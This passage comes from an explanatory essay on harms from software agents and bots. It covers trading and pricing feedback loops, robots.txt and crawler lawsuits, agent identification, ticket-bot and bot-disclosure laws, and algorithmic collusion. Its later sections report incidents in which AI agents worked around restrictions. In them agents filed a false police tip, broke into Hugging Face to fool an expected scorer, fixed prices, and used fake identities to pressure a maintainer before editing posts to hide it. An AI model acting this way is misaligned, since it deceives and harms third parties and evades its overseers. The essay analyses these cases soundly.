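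The Amazon spiral and the flash crash fit the last of these conditions better than they fit any of the three failures. Profnath and bordeebook were competing, as sellers should, and their prices still became absurd.

An essay from the peace research institute SIPRI, which the same foundation supported, cites the flash crash as a precedent for AI agents and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. That figure overstates the damage, because most of the value came back within minutes and the lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom in trades that were not later cancelled. The essay also presents the crash as an example of agents failing to communicate, but the trading programs affected one another only through orders and prices, not messages.

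SIPRI's argument about testing is better supported. Companies mostly test their own agents, one model at a time, and SIPRI found no framework that requires or enables laboratories to test their agents together. It proposes neutral test sites where agents from different companies could interact.

For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and other agents sold on behalf of businesses. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, although nobody had told the agents to value speed. As a result, answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times more advantage than making a better offer. In a real market, a bias like this would reward businesses for making their agents answer ever faster, much as stock exchanges reward fast traders.

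In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had pairs of agents choose a name from a list and rewarded them for picking the same one. Although each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, whole populations settled on one name. Some groups consistently preferred certain names even when a single agent had no preference, so testing an agent alone could not have revealed the bias. A minority of agents that kept using another name could also switch the whole group to it. The choice of name was harmless, and the experiment is best taken as evidence that group behaviour can differ from individual behaviour.

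There is less evidence from outside simulations. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an AI agent that gave too many discounts. Anthropic added a second agent to manage the first. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night. Both ran on Anthropic's models, which may be why the manager shared the weakness it was supposed to correct.

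In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents email, a chat server and control of their own computers, then let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The problems they recorded included unsafe habits that spread from one agent to another and exchanges between agents that kept using computing resources for no useful purpose. The researchers were looking for failures, so these cases show that such problems can happen but not how often. Apart from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, no group of AI agents is known to have done damage on a scale that regulators would have noticed in 2010.

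### What changes when agents can talk

A trading program can influence another only by changing a number that the other program reads. This limits what can go wrong, and it is why someone could calculate from two prices that the fly book's price was growing by a factor of 1.2684 each round. AI agents can send each other requests, reasons, false reports and instructions. One agent can persuade another to drop a precaution, or pass on a planted instruction, as the Morris II worm did between email assistants. Such an exchange has no fixed growth rate to calculate, and the same two agents might behave differently the next time.

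SIPRI argues that earlier autonomous systems were relatively predictable because they followed known rules. This is true of each program alone. The rules used by the two sellers and the fund were easy to understand, yet nobody predicted what would happen when those programs interacted with others. Language models add to this problem because the behavior of each individual agent is also uncertain.

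Language also has advantages. People can read a conversation between agents more easily than a stream of orders, if someone keeps a record and has time to check it. An agent built on a language model can also estimate roughly what a book should cost. It might well have stopped at $200 and alerted its owner to a possible error, which neither seller's program could do. It is much less certain that an agent would still stop if another agent had given it a plausible reason for the price.

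### Old loops and new messages

The harms are familiar, such as money lost in a bad sale, wasted computing time and worse deals for customers. Feedback between programs is also an old mechanism. Years before the flash crash, Maner warned about investors who all use similar programs. Persuasion between programs, and conventions that arise in a group without anyone writing them, are new in software, though not among people.

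No known accident among AI agents has come close to the scale of the flash crash of 6 May 2010. However, the conditions for a large accident are developing, because a few companies supply the models behind very many agents. Agents that share a model may react alike to the same news, even if their owners don't know each other and gave them different instructions.

AI agents differ most from these earlier systems in how their harms can be stopped. When circuit breakers work, it is because every order passes through an exchange that can see it and stop it. Wikipedia can block a bot and restore a page because everything happens on its own site. AI agents that deal with each other by email, through websites and in shared documents have no such common place, and no one can pause their activity the way an exchange can pause trading for five seconds.

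## Sites and people who never agreed to deal with a bot

Traders accept an exchange's rules before they place an order, and anyone who runs a bot on English Wikipedia has to ask for approval first. Most of the Web has no such arrangement. A crawler can request pages from a site whose owner has never heard of it, and an AI agent can write to people who don't know it exists.

These third parties have two separate complaints, that a bot used their property without permission and that it let them think it was a person. A crawler that gives its real name may still fetch pages the owner wanted to keep from it. A chatbot that poses as a human on its own company's website deceives customers without using anyone else's property.

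### Early web robots and robots.txt

Crawlers caused trouble early in the Web's history. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes incidents from 1993 and 1994 in which robots swamped servers with rapid bursts of requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Some set off scripts that changed something on the site. For example, a robot built only to read pages could vote in a poll, because following a link was enough to record a vote. Fischer's *When Animals Attack* (2001) reports that some early crawlers crashed servers and even whole networks.

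Martijn Koster ran a website himself, and crawlers were overwhelming it, as Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) recalls. His remedy was robots.txt, a plain text file that a site's owner puts at a fixed address. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /vote/

User-agent: friendlybot
Disallow:
```

1. Before it fetches anything else, the robot requests the file.
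2. It looks for a record with its own name. If there is none, it uses the record marked with an asterisk.
3. It skips every address that begins with the text after "Disallow". Here most robots should stay out of the voting pages, while friendlybot may go anywhere, because an empty line forbids nothing.

A robot that ignores the file or gives a false name can still get the page, because the server will send it anyway. The 1994 document described the standard as "not enforced by anybody". It relied on an agreement among most of the people who wrote robots, reached on a mailing list. When Koster (1994) announced the standard that July, he wrote that the people running most robots either used it already or had promised to support it soon. The major search engines respected it too. In 2022, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made the convention a formal internet standard,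 but it remained a request rather than a form of access control.

David Eichmann, who had built a web crawler, thought different kinds of agents needed different standards of conduct. In *Ethical Web Agents* (1994), he distinguished agents that build a public service, such as a search index, from agents that act for one person. He wanted both kinds to identify themselves, make requests at a moderate pace and respect the limits that servers set. He also assumed there was no reasonable way to stop agents from spreading.

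### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

The first major test of what a site could do about an unwanted robot came six years later. Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay.

In 1999 eBay let Bidder's Edge crawl its site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence. According to the judge's opinion in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), they disagreed mainly about how Bidder's Edge should search the site. eBay wanted it to search only when one of its users asked for something, but Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site continually and keep its own copy, which made searches faster and let it alert users when an auction changed.

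The talks failed. Bidder's Edge stopped crawling when eBay asked, then started again after learning that its competitors still listed eBay's auctions. eBay had blocked 169 internet addresses by the end of November. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by using proxy servers, which pass requests on and hide where they came from.

The companies agreed that the crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, or slightly more than one a second, but disagreed about what share of eBay's total load that was.

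| Measure of load | eBay's figure | Bidder's Edge's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | Up to 1.53% | No more than 1.11% |
| Share of data transferred | Up to 1.10% | No more than 0.70% |

eBay put its damages at $45,323 to $61,804 over ten months. The judge thought the calculation was flawed, because it charged Bidder's Edge a share of eBay's whole running costs, not the extra cost of serving the crawler. eBay could not point to any disruption either. Its lawyers compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check prices. The judge answered that such robots would make up fewer than two in every hundred visitors and that the real customers would never see them.

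The judge still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's site without permission while the case continued. He based the order on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with someone's movable property. eBay's servers were private property even though the public could visit the site, and eBay had told Bidder's Edge to stop. The judge reasoned that even a small load deprived eBay of capacity it owned, and that if he allowed this crawler, other companies would send theirs until eBay's site slowed down or failed.

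The argument about other companies matters most. Twenty crawlers of the same size would have added a load equal to about 22% to 31% of eBay's traffic (20 × 1.11% and 20 × 1.53%). So allowing such bots in general can be harmful even when a single bot does almost no harm.

Fischer suggested that eBay was using trespass law to hold off personal agents, which would shop around for one customer, and warned that the ruling would hurt competition. Bidder's Edge had seen that such agents might be in a stronger position. A 1997 email exchange with one of its founders included a distinction between customers who use a tool to check a site and a company that does so repeatedly for profit.

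### Narrower rules after 2000

California's Supreme Court limited the trespass theory in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel complained that the emails wasted staff time. The court held, four to three, that lost staff time did not count and that Intel had to show actual or threatened damage to its computers or their performance. Using eBay's spare capacity would not have met this test by itself, but the threat of many more crawlers might have.

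Sites also turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which a jury had convicted Robert Morris. hiQ, a small analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that copying public pages probably did not break this law. But later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment in LinkedIn's favor.

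Pages behind a password were different. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), summarised by Mondaq, users had willingly given a company their Facebook logins. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's permission, and that the company's continued access after Facebook's written demand to stop was unauthorised.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon seemed to have a strong case under that ruling. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop from a customer's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow this. Perplexity also refused to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, as Ropes & Gray (2026) explain. (A user-agent string is a line of text with which a browser or bot names itself.)

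Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing in its complaint that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). On 9 March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold eight days later, before it took effect.

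On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. Its reasoning depends on how the Assistant works, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes from the opinion:

1. The customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer.
3. It sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.
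4. The browser carries out those instructions on Amazon's site.

The law punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges decided that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person", and that the customer was the one using it to reach Amazon, so Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent.

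Step 3 is the weak point in this reasoning, because Perplexity's servers choose each move. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what such companies do for their users, and thinks a company could cross some undefined line and become responsible itself. He compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). The facts of that case are unclear, but as he reads them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and passed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself.

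In their narrow ruling, the judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

Amazon has since relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The dispute is now about terms of use, the same grounds on which LinkedIn won its case against hiQ. But hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's terms itself, while the clearest breach here may be by Amazon's own customers, whom Amazon presumably does not want to sue.

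### Visitor or crawler

An agent such as Comet's has some features of a human visitor and some of a crawler. This complicates Eichmann's distinction between agents that build a service and agents that serve one person, which looked simple in 1994.

| | Person | Crawler | Agent acting for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the visit | Wants something from the site | Collects pages for later use by others | Its user wants something from the site |
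| Pages requested | Few | As many as possible | Usually few, but it can open many quickly |
| Account | Their own | Usually none | The user's |
| Who picks the next page | The person | A fixed rule | A model, often on a company's servers |
| Who sees the advertisements | The person | Nobody | Often only the agent |

According to Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity argues that Amazon is denying people the right to have an assistant or employee act for them. On this view, customers who may visit Amazon should not have to do the clicking themselves. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes a blog post in which Perplexity also says that Amazon cares more about showing people advertisements and sponsored results than about making shopping easy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity's appeal. Comet also meets eBay's 1999 standard, because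 it searches only when a user asks.

Amazon replies that a business that buys from other businesses on customers' behalf should do so openly and accept a refusal. It says food delivery apps and online travel agencies work this way with restaurants and airlines. It also says Comet gives customers a worse shopping experience. But according to PPC Land, Amazon has tested an agent of its own, "Buy For Me", which buys products from other companies' websites.

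The old complaint that bots overload sites is weak against any single agent, which may open no more pages than its user would have. The complaint could become serious if agents make checking very easy. If a million people each told an agent to check one price every hour, the shop would receive 24 million requests a day, over twice eBay's daily searches in 2000.

Goldman argues that if any site could bar agents with a sentence in its terms, people would risk legal trouble by visiting sites without reading the terms first. He also thinks site owners need some power to exclude visitors, if only to fend off attacks, though they will tend to claim too much of it. A reasonable middle position would be that a site is entitled to know that a visitor is a program, but not always to turn it away. Neither company has offered that. Perplexity did not want its agent to be recognisable to Amazon, which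 wanted to recognise the agent in order to block it.

### How agents identify themselves

Amazon's dispute with Meta in September 2026 shows why robots.txt is little help here. Amazon had used the file in August 2025 to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. But Meta's new assistant, Muse, had no name that Amazon could put in the file, as Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Customers saw a message about an "unauthorized AI agent".

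Constantin reports Amazon's claim that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

A user-agent string would at least give an agent a name, but any program can copy another's. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers began to standardise in 2025, makes the name hard to fake by attaching a digital signature:

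1. The company behind an agent creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request, together with the name of the site it is visiting and a time after which the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. Only someone with the secret key could have made it, and nobody can reuse it later or on a different site.
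4. The site then decides what this agent may do.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests in this way, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, can check the signatures for its customers. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same method so that shops can tell shopping agents from malicious bots.

A signature proves which company sent the agent, but not that the agent will behave well or that its user approved a particular purchase. Signing is also voluntary, as obeying robots.txt was, and a company that expects sites to block its agent has good reason not to sign. Operators of early crawlers had more to gain from identifying themselves, because most sites wanted search engines to list them.

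Cloudflare tested this kind of evasion in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine listed, barred all bots in their robots.txt files, and asked Perplexity's search service about them. Perplexity returned details of what the sites contained. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was disguising its crawlers as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it and had confused crawlers with assistants that fetch a page because a user asked about it. Under the second argument, site owners would have no way to refuse users' assistants, however many visited.

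### Ticket bots

Bots cause ticket sellers problems with both access and disclosure. Sellers limit how many tickets each customer can buy, but the limit works only if they can tell when several purchases come from the same buyer. A ticket bot gets around the limit by posing as many different people.

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to get around the measures that ticket sellers use to enforce limits on ticket purchases for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Act also bars anyone who took part in the evasion, or should have known of it, from selling the tickets. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and state attorneys general can bring cases.

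The FTC announced its first cases under the BOTS Act in January 2021, more than four years after the Act passed. They concerned three New York ticket brokers who had bought more than 150,000 tickets. The penalties totaled over $31 million, but the brokers could not pay that much, so the settlement required only about $3.7 million. That is roughly $25 a ticket, which is less than a broker might earn from reselling one ticket to a popular concert.

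In August 2025 the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group, accusing it of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in about a year. The company said it did not use bots. That may not be a defence, because the Act, despite its name, prohibits evading ticket limits by hand as well as with software. The following month the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits.

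This part of the Act suits AI agents well because a court can apply it without deciding whether a program counts as a bot. A fan who asks an agent to buy two tickets breaks no limit, but a broker who sends out five hundred agents under false names does. However, the rule depends on a numerical limit, and most websites have no equivalent.

### Bots that pass for people

Heckman and Wobbrock returned to the dangers of human-like agents in *Put Your Best Face Forward* (2000), two years after their paper on liability. They warned that an agent which uses ordinary language can seem intelligent without understanding anything, and that some people may take it for a real person. They thought language was probably the most persuasive human quality an agent could have, more so than a face or gestures. A shopper might then trust its advice when spending money. They advised designers to put the consumer's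 welfare ahead of technical brilliance, and to expect legal trouble if they did not.

California wrote a narrower rule in 2018, after people discovered that automated accounts had spread political messages on social media. Since July 2019, it has been illegal to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

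The definition fits AI agents poorly. Under this law, a bot is an automated online account on which all or substantially all of the actions do not come from a person. If an agent answers a third of the messages in its owner's mailbox, the account is not a bot, and the law does not protect a stranger who gets one of those answers. The law also covers only deception about sales and elections, so it does not apply to an agent that poses as a worried neighbour to get someone's address.

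Such laws are hard to enforce if nobody can reliably identify a bot. In 2017 Onur Varol and colleagues used software that scores accounts by their behaviour to estimate that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter told investors that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts. Elon Musk disputed Twitter's figure in 2022 when he tried to withdraw from buying the company. The two estimates measure different things, since some bots don't send spam and some fake accounts are run by people.

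Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser raised a more basic objection in 2020. They tested a widely used detection tool on accounts whose owners they already knew, and it mistook many people for bots and many bots for people. Small error rates matter a great deal when bots are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90% of the bots but also flags 10% of the people:

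flagged accounts = (0.9 × 500) + (0.1 × 9,500) = 450 + 950 = 1,400

The detector would flag 14% of the accounts as bots when only 5% were, and about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to people. A detector that sounds accurate could therefore produce an estimate that is far too high, though Varol's may still be right. Language models have presumably made detection harder, since a bot no longer has to repeat itself.

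The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem of detection by making the company that develops a system responsible for disclosure. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the company must design any system meant to interact directly with people so that it informs them they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty is not limited to sales or elections, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

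This rule easily covers an ordinary chatbot, but what it requires is less clear when an agent writes to a stranger from its owner's email address. The developer could add a line to every such message, but the owner may be able to delete it, and the stranger may not know which sentences the line refers to.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

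In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported.

The harm was small because a filter happened to catch the message. A believable tip could have taken up days of detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Both complaints apply here, since the police had not agreed to take part in a test of an AI model and were not told that the tip came from one.

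The closest precedent is the robot that voted in an online poll in the early 1990s. In both cases a program changed something on a stranger's site although nobody had asked it to. The robot voted by following a link, which a site could prevent by listing the voting page in robots.txt or requiring visitors to press a button. A button would not have been enough to stop Claude, which could fill in a form with text it wrote itself. The disclosure rules would not have helped much either, because California's rule covers sales and votes, and a police form that asks for information has no obvious place for the agent to say what it is.

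Anthropic could have prevented the tip by keeping the test off the live internet, as it has since decided to do. Some customers' agents need the live internet, so the nearest equivalent for them would be a rule that the agent may read any page but needs approval before it submits anything to a site its user has not named. That rule would not have stopped every intrusion. In a UK government test the same month, another Claude model made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, and an agent willing to do that might also look for a way around the rule.

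### What is new for third parties

Neither injury is new. Sites were paying for unwanted traffic in 1993, and swindlers had pretended to be other people long before that.

Today's crawlers still burden servers by requesting too many pages, as earlier bots did. A newer problem is the agent that works in a customer's own browser, signed in to the customer's account, while a company elsewhere directs it. Courts have not settled whether the visitor is then the customer or the company. Heckman and Wobbrock anticipated the problem of undisclosed bots in 2000, but few programs of that time could have passed as human for long.

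The scale has grown. Bidder's Edge accounted for less than 2% of eBay's requests. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that bots accounted for at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, though only about 35% of page views. Bots cost more to serve because they fetch obscure pages that the servers do not keep ready. No comparable figure exists for how many people have unknowingly dealt with an AI agent, and past attempts to count social bots suggest that any such figure would deserve caution.

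Robots.txt still works for crawlers whose owners want sites to accept them. For agents that act for one user, sites need a way to identify the agent, such as signatures, and a rule about when a site may turn away an agent that has properly identified itself. Individuals are in a weaker position because they have no server to check a signature. Someone who opens an email depends on the agent's developer, or on their own email provider, to tell them that a program wrote it.

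## Harmful conduct that nobody programmed

Nobody asked the Claude model for the false tip it sent to the Philadelphia police, or wrote a rule that would produce one. In harm of this kind, a system meets its goal in a harmful way that no designer programmed and no user requested.

Harmful conduct that an agent learned from training or experience can look the same to the victim as other failures. Knight Capital's losses, by contrast, came from leftover code, and the imaginary softbot deleted a research paper because of a careless instruction. A better instruction may only make learned conduct less likely.

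### Programs that learned not to compete

The closest earlier case concerns prices. The two Amazon booksellers drove up the price of a book about flies through fixed rules, but economists wondered whether programs could also learn to keep prices high without being programmed to.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. Under ordinary competition, each firm would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. In every period, each firm's pricing program chose one of 15 prices in and around that range. The programs chose simultaneously and did not exchange messages.

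Each program used a method called Q-learning. It remembered only the two prices from the period before, so it could find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation it kept a score, Q, for each of the 15 prices, which estimated the present and future profit from charging that price. After every period it updated one score:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation)

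The learning rate α sets how far a single result moves the score, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In an example with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a price with a score of 4.0 earns a profit of 0.3 and leads to a situation where the best score is 5.0. Its new score is 0.85 × 4.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.0), or about 4.16. The formula has no term for cooperation. The programs began by choosing prices almost at random and gradually came to choose whichever price had the highest score.

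Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome like this:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopolist. With two firms, the average gain was usually between 0.7 and 0.9. It was 0.85 in the main example, and it fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

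High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and over the next several periods both prices climbed back to roughly their earlier levels. The price cut usually cost the first program more in later profits than it gained at the time. Without being shown how, the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how human cartels hold together.

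### From the laboratory to the petrol station

In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods of practice to settle down. For a firm that changed its prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and its customers and costs would change in that time.

Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues suggested. But Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues found in 2022 that the coordination broke down when programs trained in one setting competed against unfamiliar programs in another, unless the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that the learning rule also affected prices, which were much closer to competitive levels when a program also learned from what it would have earned at other prices.

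In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in Germany's retail petrol market, where stations must report their price changes to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available there around 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals.

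Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28% when both appeared to adopt the software and did not change when only one did. The rise began roughly a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

This is good evidence that pricing software can cost drivers money, but weaker evidence that the software learned to coordinate, because the researchers could not inspect it. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown that a fixed rule can also raise prices if it reacts so quickly that rivals gain nothing by undercutting it.

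RealPage's rent software, which Chan and colleagues mention as a possible cause of higher rents, often appears alongside these studies, but the legal complaint is different. The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private data about their rents and leases, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. If so, people designed the harmful part. A settlement proposed in November 2025, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, would restrict its use of competitors' recent private data. That restriction would not affect Calvano's programs, which needed only each other's public prices.

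### Pricing agents built on language models

The objection about training time doesn't apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into a market much like Calvano's. Without any training in that market, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level within 300 periods.

Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected the prices they charged. Agents whose instructions emphasized long-run profit charged more than agents that were also told that a lower price usually sells more. Neither group was told to coordinate, but the first group wrote more often in their plans about avoiding a price war. A shopkeeper could easily write the first group's instructions without suspecting that they might raise prices across the market.

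Unlike these agents, those tested by Andon Labs, a company that runs AI agents in simulated businesses, could talk to each other. The company reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, proposed common prices to its three competitors, who agreed. That instruction practically invited bad behaviour, and no real customer paid more. Still, the agent went straight to an explicit price-fixing deal. Competition authorities usually look for evidence of such deals, which Calvano's programs could never have left behind.

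### Tay

Users can also change how a system behaves after its release. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Some of the offensive messages were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat, which is closer to a design mistake than to learning. Tay shows that a company may not know what its system will say after users have tried to manipulate it, but it is a poor precedent for an agent that works out for itself how to reach a goal.

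### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into that way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting.

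About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. California is now suing OpenAI over the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to find clues about how to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check their work. They had worked out early on how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, they believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so any of the agents could have received full marks by handing in the code.

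The agents organised themselves far more than the software in any earlier case. One agent with a large computing budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents had nearly used up their budgets, and others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. Some agents introduced digital signatures to guard against impostors. According to Wijk and colleagues, an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to work together in some situations. That may explain part of the cooperation, but the investigators did not have permission to look into training.

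Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. One agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would mean manipulating a person, and the other agent complied. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

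The three investigators could not read transcripts that were often millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The percentages for motives are therefore much less certain than the number of messages or the fact that the break-in happened. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

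### The maintainer who said no

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that its own test had gone wrong. It had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had also left them connected to the real internet and switched off some of their safety filters, both of which are common in such tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.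 The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

A careless set-up was part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, and nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

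During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character. If it had good reason to think so, its conduct would look more like acting than fraud. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

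Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more than half the time, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it kept attacking in only 3 of 25 runs, which is still too many for an agent with internet access.

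The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake were often bad. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was a machine, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it treated the 2026 dates as proof that the world was artificial. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the cause is training that rewarded models for finishing tasks. They had no access to the training, however, and describe their evidence for that explanation as indirect.

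In some other incidents, the model's conduct was easier to excuse. Anthropic describes tests in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet.

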